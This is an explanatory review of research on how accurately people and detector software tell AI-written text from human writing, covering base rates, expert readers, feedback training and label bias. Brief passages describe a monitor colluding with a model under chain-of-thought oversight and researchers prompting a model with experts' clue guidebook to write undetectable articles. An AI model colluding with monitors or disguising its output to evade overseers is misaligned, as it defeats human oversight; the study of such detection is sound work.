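# How reliably reviewers, moderators and overseers can tell AI-written reasoning from human reasoning

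## Background: authorship, error rates and what an overseer has to decide

A language model is an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text by predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Journals, conferences and websites now have rules that treat AI-written text differently from human-written text, and applying those rules requires a person or software to tell the two apart. *Provenance* means whether a text came from a person, an AI or both. *Provenance-dependent oversight* is any check or rule that works only if AI-written and human-written text can be told apart. Experiments can measure how often the person checking gets it right, and under what conditions.

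The organisers of a scientific conference oversee its peer reviewers, the researchers who judge each other's papers. One aim of ICML's *LLM Policy*, the reviewing rules of a large machine learning conference, is to keep human assessment in the process, and in 2026 some ICML reviewers agreed not to use language models. If one of them appears to have broken that promise, the organisers have to decide whether to delete the review and whether to reject the reviewer's own paper. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe both penalties in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* and note that a person checked every flagged review first.

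A forum moderator makes smaller decisions, and many more of them. LessWrong, a forum for long essays on reasoning and AI, automatically rejects posts that score too high on its AI detection software. Its moderators argue that readers take a post as testimony about what the author believes, and that authors may not believe sentences they didn't write. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) reports interviews with fifteen volunteer Reddit moderators, held when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The moderators said that spotting AI posts was slow work, that the signs they relied on were imperfect, and that they took care before accusing a member.

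AI companies also need to know whether the human judgements they collect for training came from people. They pay workers to compare pairs of model answers, then train new models on the choices. If a worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the company records a model's opinion as a person's and can't tell from the click alone. Researchers who need human data already take precautions against this. For *IDEALENS*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) needed 50 human-written stories, and they had 17 computer science graduate students and faculty write them in person because online workers might have used AI.

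### Why AI text has a default style

A language model writes one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and the software picks one of the likelier words. Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024) explain in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* that this tends to make the output more predictable than human prose, because people choose unlikely words more often. The usual measure of predictability is *perplexity*, which is low when a model would have given each word in the text a high probability.

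Predictability doesn't explain why so many chatbots came to favour particular words. The best evidence on that concerns a later stage, in which developers adjust a finished model using those paid comparisons. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before this stage and one from after it, continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The earlier version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the later version used it 51.4 times. They then recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to imitate the workforce that AI companies often hire, and showed them pairs of abstracts that were similar in length but contained many or few of the favoured words. Participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4% of the time.

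That preference is tiny, but the theory is that training on many such choices amplifies it. The theory is plausible but far from settled. Juzek and Ward tested one model family and excluded almost half of their participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Raters also liked the rich abstracts less when they contained "nuanced", the word whose use had risen most, perhaps because it had become conspicuous by then.

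*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) similarly attributes headings, lists and bold type to raters rewarding answers that look organised. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human writing and found that all 13 overused "However" at the start of a sentence, by 332% on average, and 12 overused numbered lists. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), models not yet trained to follow instructions often came closer to human style than the finished models, though this varied by language.

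*Stylometry* is the use of counts and statistics about writing style to infer authorship. A *detector* is software that estimates whether an AI wrote a text, usually from stylistic traces. Several methods can move a text away from a model's default style. *Paraphrasing* rewords the text while keeping its meaning. *Style transfer* rewrites or generates text so that it resembles a particular writer or group. A *humanizer* is a commercial tool marketed as making AI text read as human. *Fine-tuning*, the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of texts, can change the default itself. Unlike stylistic traces, a *watermark* is a hidden, checkable signal that someone places in a text or causes to appear in it.

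### Who wrote the words and who had the ideas

*Prose provenance* is who wrote the words of a text, and *idea provenance* is who decided its claims, steps and organisation. In peer review, the words and the ideas can come from different sources. A reviewer who finds three faults in a paper and types them up has supplied both. A reviewer who asks a chatbot for the faults and then explains them in their own words has supplied only the words. A reviewer who jots down three faults and has the chatbot turn the notes into paragraphs has supplied only the ideas. A reviewer who uploads the paper and submits the chatbot's output unchanged has supplied neither.

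Rules differ in which of these they apply to, and some are unclear about it. LessWrong's rule is about wording, so authors may use arguments that a model helped to find, provided they write the text themselves. A conference that wants human assessment should worry at least as much about reviewers who rewrite a chatbot's objections, whom a check on wording would miss.

Many real texts fit none of the four descriptions neatly. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on the mathematics of detection, discloses that it was written in repeated cycles of human questions, AI responses, human judgement, AI criticism and human revision. Labelling such a text "human" or "AI" leaves out nearly all of that history.

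Counting errors requires a definition of "AI-written". *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) counts a human text as AI prose once a model has revised it at all, and the lightest revisions in one of its datasets change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram, a commercial detector, applies an AI label only past a certain amount of editing, but it is unclear how much that is in practice. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human abstracts after a light AI edit. The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS (2026), a machine learning conference, tried proofreading and light copy-editing on ten passages and got no flags, but ten passages is a very small sample. Whether a flag on an edited abstract is a mistake depends on whether the rule in question allows editing.

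Reading the visible reasoning of a system already known to be an AI is a different task from detecting AI authorship, and a person could be excellent at it but very poor at spotting an AI-written essay. Many models write out intermediate steps, a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and safety researchers read these for signs of bad intentions. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, score such reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and on coverage (whether it contains every step needed to reach the answer). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. It can fail if, for example, the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model.

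### Measures of error

*Accuracy* is the share of all texts that a reader or detector labels correctly. It combines two rates that are better kept separate. The *detection rate*, or true positive rate, is the share of AI-written texts flagged as AI. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts flagged as AI.

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone then picks a threshold above which the text counts as AI. A lower threshold catches more AI texts but also wrongly flags more human texts. *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

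A detector can have a high AUROC and still flag too many human writers to be useful. Suppose that 5% of human texts score above every AI text, and the other 95% score below every AI text. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch a single AI text also flags that 5% of human texts. Fraser and colleagues note that some researchers therefore prefer to fix a very low false positive rate and report the detection rate at that level.

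There is also a ceiling on what any detector can do with a given text. In a test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, Schnell shows, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of writing are. It is 0 if people and models are equally likely to produce each possible text, and 1 if no text could come from both. Cleverer software can approach this limit but never beat it. Paraphrasing can lower TV. To gain on the limit, an overseer needs more evidence, such as a longer text, earlier drafts or the author's answers to questions.

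### Why a half-and-half test flatters the reader

Experiments commonly use equal numbers of human and AI texts. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), for example, gave its readers sets of 60 articles, 30 of each. An even split is sensible for measuring skill, but the results are a poor guide to how much to trust a reader who flags a text as AI-written, because outside the laboratory one kind of text is often much rarer than the other.

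Across ten kinds of text, ordinary readers were right roughly 59% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, a reader with that accuracy on both the AI texts and the human texts flags 59 of the AI texts and wrongly flags 369 (41%) of the 900 human texts. Of the 428 flags, 59 are correct, or about 14%, compared with 10% if the reader picked texts at random. If half the texts were AI-written, 59% of the same reader's flags would be correct.

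Accuracy is 59% in both settings, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Someone who labels all 1,000 texts "human" without reading them would score 90%.

We can now replace the reader with a detector that has a 97% detection rate and a 0.01% false positive rate, the figures Desai and colleagues measured for one of Google's Gemini models.

| Of 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-written | Reader, 59% right on each kind | Detector, 97% and 0.01% |
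|---|---|---|
| AI texts flagged | 59 | 97 |
| AI texts missed | 41 | 3 |
| Human texts flagged | 369 | 0.09 on average |
| Share of flags that are correct | about 14% | about 99.9% |

An average of 0.09 means one false accusation in about eleven batches of this size. The general formula, where *p* is the share of texts that are AI-written, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false positive rate, is

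$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{pD}{pD + (1-p)F}$$

The ratio of *D* to *F* matters most, because a flag multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by that ratio. The ratio is about 1.4 (59/41) for the reader and 9,700 for the detector. If one text in 1,000 is AI-written, about 91% of the detector's flags are correct, compared with about 0.1% of the reader's. The ratio in Schnell's example falls between these two. With a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate, 16% of flags are correct when 1% of essays are AI-written, and 95% when half are.

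The overseer seldom knows *p*, which varies widely between similar venues. When the NeurIPS organisers ran the detector Pangram over recent conference papers, it gave its maximum score to 28.2% of the 2026 position papers, 2.1% of a sample from another track of the same conference, and none of 204 papers from a 2025 conference on similar subjects. Pangram's own analysis of ICLR 2026, also a machine learning conference, rated 21% of the peer reviews as fully AI-generated. These figures are subject to the detector's errors, but errors of a plausible size would not produce such large differences.

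*D* and *F* also vary, because misses depend on the model that wrote the AI text and false positives depend on the kind of human text a detector checks (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) found that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts but missed most of the abstracts that one new Meta model had rewritten.

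Human readers are also at a disadvantage outside the laboratory because nobody tells them to be suspicious. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which people were right 85% of the time when they knew that their conversation partner might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time when they had not been warned.

### Sorting a queue and punishing a person

Whether an error rate is good enough depends on what the overseer uses the flags for. If a moderator has 1,000 posts to check, 100 of them AI-written, a detector with Schnell's rates would flag 95 of the AI posts (95%) and 45 of the human ones (5%). The flags are very useful for choosing what to read first, because the moderator reads 140 posts instead of 1,000 and misses only five AI-written ones. They are a terrible basis for bans, though, because 45 of the people flagged have done nothing wrong.

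Nakajima and Mizuno also observe that a false flag leaves an honest author to contest the verdict, while a miss harms the reviewers and editors who take the text for the author's own. Desai and colleagues consider a false accusation far worse, and call a near-zero false positive rate essential for any serious detector. When a flag can lead to punishment, the number of innocent people accused matters as well as the rate. A false positive rate of 0.1% among 20,000 honest authors means 20 false accusations. Rates this low are also hard to measure precisely. Pangram made one error in 5,000, and Nakajima and Mizuno's 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 0.11%.

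An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one group. Schnell recounts that in 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors flagged an average of 61.3% of them as AI-written. Those tools are long out of date. The problem still matters for penalties because someone whose natural style resembles a model's may be flagged repeatedly, which makes a second flag much weaker evidence than it seems.

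Some institutions already base the consequence on the strength of the evidence. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism community, uses detector scores only to label posts, in broad bands such as "Partly AI-written". Authors can see the label while drafting and can dispute it, and the moderators set the bands to under-report AI writing. NeurIPS went further. It required position papers to be substantially human-written and rejected 178 without a normal right of appeal, some on the detector score alone and others on a lower score combined with further evidence, such as an author's declaration that they had used no AI. For another 123, it asked authors to show, from saved versions, that the substance was theirs before the AI edits.

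A detector score alone cannot justify a penalty. Schnell sets out four things to show between a score and a penalty: that the text resembles AI writing, that an AI produced it, that this person used the AI, and that the use broke the rule. A detector can help with the first two. The last two need evidence about the person and the rule, and a writer may have used a model in a way the rule allows.

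## Ordinary readers judging ten kinds of text

The reader in the worked example above is right 59% of the time, which was the average participant's accuracy in *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assembled 500 texts in ten genres, half written by people and half by language models, and asked 214 participants to judge which kind of author wrote each text they saw. After quality screening, the researchers kept 7,943 of 9,164 judgements, or about 37 per participant and 16 per text.

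With that many judgements, 59% accuracy isn't luck, so untrained readers can tell the difference to some extent. They found structured and factual formats easier to judge than more complex genres, and their accuracy also depended on which model had written the text. An average over ten genres is therefore only a rough guide for a moderator who sees just one. Accuracy also varied with participants' personal characteristics, but not with age.

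Participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". This means they wrongly flag fewer honest writers and miss more AI texts, but it barely changes the share of flags that are correct. Fiedler and Döpke found a similar pattern in an experiment with 63 university lecturers, who recognised 57% of AI-written academic excerpts and 64% of human ones. Given 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-written, such lecturers would flag 57 AI texts and 324 human ones. About 15% of their flags would be correct, compared with 14% for the reader in the example.

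Kalashnikova and colleagues also ran two automated detection tools on their texts. The tools were 88% accurate, far better than the participants but well below the detector in the example. If the tools misclassified human and AI texts at the same rate, and one text in ten were AI-written, only 45% of the texts they flagged would be AI-written.

The researchers see the gap in accuracy between people and software as a reason to combine them, but on these numbers alone it is a weak one. If a reader who is right 59% of the time disagrees with software that is right 88% of the time, and their errors are independent, the software is right in about 84% of the disagreements. A reader who overrules it will usually make the result worse, unless they can tell when the software is likely to fail.

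### Tests on news, and a review of 30 studies

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) concluded in *Can Humans Tell?* that people can't tell AI text from human text at all. On their website, JudgeGPT, participants read news fragments and rated each on two sliders, one from "machine" to "human" and the other from "fake" to "legitimate". Separating the two questions was a good idea, because who wrote a story doesn't determine whether it is true. Across 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, human and machine fragments received almost the same average score on the machine-human slider, with a difference of 0.04 standard deviations. The average for each of the six models was close to the midpoint, and small open models passed for human at least as well as GPT-4o.

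However, the experiment is poorly suited to that conclusion. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written, because the researchers mainly wanted to compare models. If the judgements followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing, which is too few to show whether readers had a slight ability to tell human from machine writing or none. The published counts are also inconsistent, because 1,054 people judging at least five fragments each would have made at least 5,270 judgements, more than twice the number reported.

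Participants who said they were familiar with fake news were more accurate about the source (a correlation of 0.35), but this finding is hard to interpret. Nearly all the fragments were machine-written, so a suspicious person would score well without being able to tell human text from machine text. Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, which they attribute to fatigue. Such a decline would matter a lot to a moderator working through a long queue, but the evidence for it is weak. The median participant judged 12 fragments and three-quarters judged 22 or fewer, so the decline comes from a small and unusually persistent group.

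The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* covers 30 studies from 2025 and 2026, with accuracies from 28% to 100%. Both extremes come from tiny groups, with 20 language instructors scoring 28% on translations from English into Arabic and two expert poets scoring 100% on poetry. More typical results include 56% for medical school admissions readers judging personal statements, 54% for experienced surgeons judging full-length manuscripts in their own field, and 49.9% for trainee teachers judging school essays. For the seven studies of application statements and academic writing, the average weighted by number of participants was 58%, almost the same as in *TURING*.

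The review's overall conclusion that people are unreliable covers text, images and voices together, and people did better on images and voices than on text. Of its 34 accuracy estimates, eight were clearly above chance: all three for voices, three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

The count for text understates how well readers do, because the review calculated its margins of error from the number of readers rather than the number of judgements. In one included study, two people who assessed applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With two readers, even a perfect score gives a 95% interval that extends down to 34%, so this study could not have counted as clearly above chance however many statements they read. Some people are evidently very good at the task. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing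 tasks* also reports high accuracy for experienced readers and near-chance scores for everyone else.

Readers do not necessarily do worse with each new generation of models. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) gave untrained people five passages each and asked them to rate every passage on a four-point scale from definitely human to definitely machine. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* gives the resulting accuracies as 58% for GPT-2 and 50% for its successor, GPT-3. Participants in *TURING* scored 59% five years later, though the experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. GPT-3 came out before developers routinely adjusted models to raters' preferences. That adjustment probably gave chatbots some of the words they overuse, so later models may be easier to recognise.

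### Why readers make the same mistakes

An older experiment suggests that readers' accuracy is low because they rely on the same misleading cues, not because they guess at random. Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked people to judge profile texts from the dating site OkCupid, the rental site Airbnb and the freelancing site Guru.com. According to Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, with no meaningful difference between the sites. But they tended to agree with one another, wrongly taking first-person pronouns, mentions of family life, informal language and correct grammar as signs of a human writer.

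A model probably produces such signs because it learns from text that people wrote, and people write their dating profiles in the first person and mention their families.

A cue is useful only if it is more common in one kind of text than in the other. Suppose a reader labels every first-person profile "human" and every other profile "AI". If 70% of human profiles and 70% of AI profiles use the first person, the reader correctly labels 70% of the human profiles and 30% of the AI profiles, for an average accuracy of 50%. If the model instead uses the first person in 80% of its profiles, accuracy falls to 45%. Hancock worries that developers could deliberately tune a model to produce the cues that readers trust until its text seems more human than human writing does.

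Shared mistakes also make it less useful to take a vote among several readers. If 15 readers were each right 59% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right about 76% of the time. Readers who trust the same misleading cue make their mistakes on the same texts, so a vote among them improves accuracy much less. Moderators who all agree that a post is AI-written may be relying on the same cue.

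Participants in *TURING* could justify their answers by choosing from a list of descriptions. Those who found a text monotonous, or lacking in cohesion or coherence, tended to label it "AI", but giving such reasons had very little effect on accuracy. That fits the earlier finding, but another result fits it less well. After statistical correction, none of the linguistic features that Kalashnikova and colleagues measured had a robust effect on participants' judgements. If everyone relied on the same surface cues in every genre, some of those features should have shown an effect. Perhaps readers use different cues for different genres, so the effects cancel out across the full set.

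### Teaching readers with immediate feedback

People rarely find out whether they were right about who wrote a text, which may be why wrong ideas about AI writing survive. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, tested whether feedback would help people detect AI texts. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of Czech texts ranging from blogs and fiction to transcribed speech, and asked it to continue each one in the same manner and style. They then cut both its continuation and the human original to about 100 words. This produced 672 pairs of passages, with both passages in each pair on the same topic.

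The 254 participants were native Czech speakers with an average age of 24, recruited mostly through a university's pool of volunteers and students. Each saw 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three that checked whether they were paying attention. For every pair, they said which passage was easier to read, which one a human had written, and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw the correct answer after each pair, and the other saw only their overall results at the end.

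The group without feedback was right 55.4% of the time (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 58.7%), and the group with feedback was right 65.1% of the time (62.4% to 67.8%). Only the feedback group improved during the session. Taken literally, the researchers' statistical model implies that this group's accuracy rose from roughly 55% on the first pairs to roughly 75% on the last. But the raw scores fluctuate a lot, and the feedback group was consistently ahead only in the second half of the session.

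Participants found the AI passage easier to read in about 70% of pairs, but their clearest misconception was a tendency to assume that the easier passage was the human one. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were almost eight times higher when they found the human passage more readable. With feedback, the odds were only about 3.4 times higher, so participants had partly unlearned the assumption.

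Participants without feedback also expected AI text to be formal, tightly connected and heavy on nouns. They did well when the AI passage fit these expectations and badly when it didn't. The expectations had little measurable effect in the feedback group. A few people without feedback were wrong on most of their pairs, but nobody in the feedback group was. This suggests that those few had noticed a real difference between the passages but mistaken which one was AI-written.

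Participants without feedback made most of their errors when they felt most certain, and at the top of the confidence scale they were right less than half the time. Participants with feedback were about as confident on average (4.2, compared with 4.3 without it), but their high confidence did go with high accuracy. These confidence results are the most worrying part of the experiment for anyone who oversees others, because teachers and moderators are most likely to accuse someone when they feel sure. Those who have never checked their own record have little basis for treating that feeling as evidence.

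In both groups, participants who said they often used language models were no better at telling AI text from human text than those who said they rarely used them.

Earlier attempts at training had mixed results. Clark and colleagues tried written instructions, labelled examples and side-by-side comparisons. Only the examples significantly improved accuracy, and only to about 55%. Milička and colleagues note that Jakesch's team also gave some participants immediate feedback, which didn't help. The Czech participants may have succeeded partly because their task was uniform, with one model, one prompt and a matched human passage always beside the AI one. The experiment had no follow-up after the last pair, so it is unclear whether the skill would last or carry over to another model.

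### Comparing the Czech result with *TURING*

In *TURING*, practice brought a gain of only 0.1% to 0.2%, which Kalashnikova and colleagues call negligible. Participants in the Czech experiment who practised without seeing the answers didn't improve either, which suggests that readers can't discover that a cue is misleading through repetition alone.

The 65% and 59% scores are not directly comparable, because judging a pair is easier than judging a single text. A person who sees both texts only has to pick the one that seems more like AI writing, rather than decide whether a single text seems enough like it. Chein and colleagues used both formats in a 2024 experiment and found higher accuracy with pairs.

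A standard model of perception gives a rough idea of how much easier pairs are. Suppose that each text gives the reader an impression of how AI-like it is, that these impressions follow a bell curve for each kind of text, and that the average AI text lies *d* standard deviations above the average human text. For single texts, the best policy is to answer "AI" whenever the impression falls above the halfway point between the two averages. For pairs, it is to pick the text that gives the stronger impression. The chances of being right are

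$$\text{single text: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \qquad \text{pair: } \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point *x* standard deviations above its average. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent impressions varies more than either impression does alone. We can use these formulas to convert each group's score into the other format.

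| Group | Score on single texts | Score on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| *TURING* participants | 59% (measured) | 63% (estimated) |
| Czech participants without feedback | 54% (estimated) | 55% (measured) |
| Czech participants with feedback | 61% (estimated) | 65% (measured) |

Moderators and reviewers usually judge single texts. On this estimate, if the Czech participants with feedback did the same, they would be only about two points ahead of the untrained people in *TURING*, and the benefit of feedback would shrink from about ten points to seven. These figures are averages over a short session, including the early pairs, when participants had barely started to learn, so a longer course might well help more.

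By this estimate, the Czech task was also harder for a beginner, even though pairs are easier to judge. This may be because the passages were only about 100 words long, and because GPT-4o had 500 words of human prose to imitate and an instruction to match its style. The language may also matter, although Milička and colleagues expected Czech to make the task easier, because models see less Czech than English in training and might write it less convincingly.

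### How a "human" or "AI" label changes ratings

Readers often form a view of a text's origin from a label, an accusation or a rumour before they read it. In *Bot or not*, published in a psychology journal in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University in the United States studied how such labels affect readers of fiction. They had 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. They told each reader, sometimes falsely, that a human or an AI had written the story.

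Readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). They also rated stories higher when they believed a person had written them. AI stories that the researchers had presented as human got the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

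In two further experiments, 905 people read stories written by humans and by AI and did no better than chance at guessing which were which. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI guessed better, but those who considered themselves knowledgeable about fiction did not. An experienced editor's feel for good prose may therefore be little help in spotting AI authorship, and it could even mislead an editor who assumes that the better story is the human one.

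With only three stories on each side, a different choice of human stories could easily reverse the AI's lead. The evidence for the label's effect is stronger, because the same stories appeared under both labels. Other research also supports this effect. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments on such labels with a total of 27,491 participants, and the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports that the prejudice persisted even when researchers tried to reduce it.

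A mistaken label can therefore harm a writer even if no penalty follows. If a forum marks a human-written post as AI-written, readers may think less of the post, and most couldn't tell from the text that the label is wrong. The same bias could lead a reviewer who merely suspects that a paper is AI-written to rate its quality lower. The experiments used stories and poems, and the effect may be smaller for technical writing, since readers can judge an argument or a result partly on its merits.

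## Frequent AI users judging 300 articles

Some people are far better at spotting AI text than the average reader. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer sought out such people and had five of them judge 300 articles. The majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article.

### How the researchers found the five experts

Russell and colleagues first hired five native English speakers through the freelancing website Upwork and had each judge the same 60 articles. Four scored close to chance, but the fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, got almost all of them right. The researchers then recruited ten more freelancers with a similar background, all writers or editors who often used language models and had experience editing their output.

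The ten newcomers took a test of five articles, each of which at least three of the original readers had misjudged. Five newcomers got at least four right and went on to judge the rest of the 60 articles, and four of them reached the required 90%. Those four and the original high scorer became the "experts" who judged the other 240 articles.

The paper's title therefore slightly overstates how well frequent users detect AI writing. Of the eleven participants who often used AI for writing, only five passed the five-article qualifying test. Some of the other six may also have been good, since a reader who would get 80% of such hard articles right fails the test about a quarter of the time. Someone guessing would pass 19% of the time but would have almost no chance of then scoring 90% on 60 articles, so the five who qualified were skilled.

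The four original readers who did badly flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written. Their average confidence was 4.0 out of 5, not far below the experts' 4.4. Three of them had rarely or never used AI. The fourth used ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama daily, but worked in finance and operations and didn't use them for writing. This is only one case, but it may help explain why Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they detected it, since they didn't ask what people used it for.

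### The articles and the attempts to disguise them

The human articles came from eight American publications, including the New York Times, National Geographic and Scientific American, and averaged roughly 650 to 800 words. For each one, the researchers asked a language model to write a counterpart from the title, subtitle, approximate length and publication. The experts saw one article at a time, without its title, and labelled it human or AI without ever learning whether they were right. They also rated their confidence, highlighted the passages that had influenced them and wrote a paragraph of explanation.

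Each of the five rounds had 30 human and 30 AI articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in round one, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them in round two. For round three, GPT-4o paraphrased its own articles sentence by sentence. The researchers gave it the names of real people from the human versions, because the experts had learned to recognise its invented names. Round four used o1-pro, a reasoning model that the experts had no experience with because OpenAI released it during the experiments.

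In round five, the researchers used a prompt, rather than a commercial humanizer, to make AI articles harder to detect. They paid each expert $45 for a list of the clues that expert used and combined the lists into a guidebook. They then gave o1-pro the guidebook and examples of human and AI articles, and told it to write articles that a reader with the same guidebook could not identify as AI-written.

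The table gives each reader's detection rate, with the false positive rate in brackets.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, humanized | All 300 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% (3%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (7%) | 90% (23%) | 97% (7%) |
| Expert 2 | 97% (0%) | 80% (30%) | 87% (10%) | 90% (10%) | 87% (10%) | 88% (12%) |
| Expert 3 | 87% (7%) | 100% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 17% (0%) | 0% (3%) | 59% (2%) |
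| Expert 4 | 90% (7%) | 97% (13%) | 100% (10%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (6%) |
| Expert 5 | 93% (0%) | 93% (7%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (0%) | 93% (1%) |
| Majority vote | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) | 99% (0%) |

On average, a single expert detected 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones, for an accuracy of 91%. Four experts had qualified partly on the round-one articles, so that round is not an independent test of them. Excluding it barely changes the averages, which become 86% detected and 6.2% wrongly flagged.

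Individual experts sometimes failed badly when the model changed. Expert 3 missed 25 of the 30 o1-pro articles and all 30 of the humanized ones. Expert 2, who had never used Claude, mistook nine of the 30 human articles in the Claude round for AI writing, although three other experts new to Claude did well.

### Why the vote did better than its members

The five experts' majority vote was right 99.7% of the time. If five readers are each right 91% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 99.3% of the time, so the experts seem to have made largely unrelated mistakes. This is probably because they looked for different things. Only Expert 1 noticed the names, even though an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Expert 4 concentrated on flow and specific details, and Expert 5 concentrated on whether the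 quotations sounded natural.

The experts had more trouble with the humanized articles individually than the majority vote suggests. Their average accuracy fell from 95% in round one to 83% in round five, and they gave the lowest possible confidence rating in 15% of their judgements. Expert 3 missed all 30 AI articles in round five, so the majority was right only when at least three of the other four experts caught the article. If those four made independent errors at their individual rates, the vote would catch all 30 only about 44% of the time, so a repeat of the round could easily miss one or two.

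The article the majority misjudged was an o1-pro piece about a possible hidden planet in the solar system, which included quotations attributed to real astronomers. The three experts who paid most attention to vocabulary and sentence structure found too little evidence in either to label the article AI-written.

### The cues that helped and the cues that misled

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the clues they mentioned. Vocabulary came up in 53% of them, usually words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". Sentence structure came up in 36%, including lists of exactly three items and the formula "not only ... but also". Originality (24%) covered safe, predictable writing without humour, and clarity (20%) covered needless explanation and irrelevant detail. Formality came up in 12%, since AI articles tended to avoid contractions and slang.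 These figures don't measure how often each clue led experts to the right answer.

The readers who scored near chance noticed some of the same features but often misread them. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the experts knew which words models tended to use. They also took neutral writing as a sign of AI, which led them to flag many human articles. They wrongly expected people to write more grammatically than models, as did the people who judged dating and rental profiles in Jakesch's experiment.

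Experts cited AI vocabulary in 88% of their explanations for paraphrased articles, compared with 70% for ordinary GPT-4o articles. This is probably because GPT-4o, which did the paraphrasing, added more of the words it tends to use. Experts also noticed that the paraphrased articles always presented quotations in the same way, for example at the end of each paragraph.

Vocabulary was a less useful clue for o1-pro. Experts cited it in 57% of correct explanations for ordinary o1-pro articles and 42% for humanized ones. They began to look for signs of a human writer instead, and observed that journalists repeat the word "says" while models use "notes" and "explains". The humanized articles named real people more often, but gave them titles such as "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than human journalists do.

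Looking for signs of human writing is risky because a model can produce them. Expert 3 treated contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as evidence of a person, but o1-pro used them freely. When experts wrongly flagged human articles as AI-written, 31% of their explanations cited vocabulary, typically because the journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial".

### Nineteen language researchers in nine languages

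In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) also tested how well people can distinguish AI text from human text at their best. Their 19 readers were students and postdoctoral researchers in language processing who all had experience with AI text and judged text in their native language. They were right 87.6% of the time on average across 16 datasets, which covered nine languages and nine domains and included text from 11 models.

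Results varied widely around the average. Readers were right about every pair of Russian news articles and 99.6% of pairs of Chinese answers to questions, but only 50.7% of pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages. A single reader scored 50.1% on tweets in four Arabic dialects. Wikipedia text may be difficult because models are trained on so much of it, and tweets because they are short.

In most of the tasks, readers saw a human text beside an AI one and had to pick the human one. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs corresponds to roughly 79% on single texts under the perception model used above for the Czech experiment. Only the Arabic tweets and a set of Russian academic summaries were shown as single texts, and one reader scored 80% on the summaries. The Chinese student essays are better evidence of skill, because in one version one, both or neither of the two essays could be AI-written, and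 three readers still averaged 97%.

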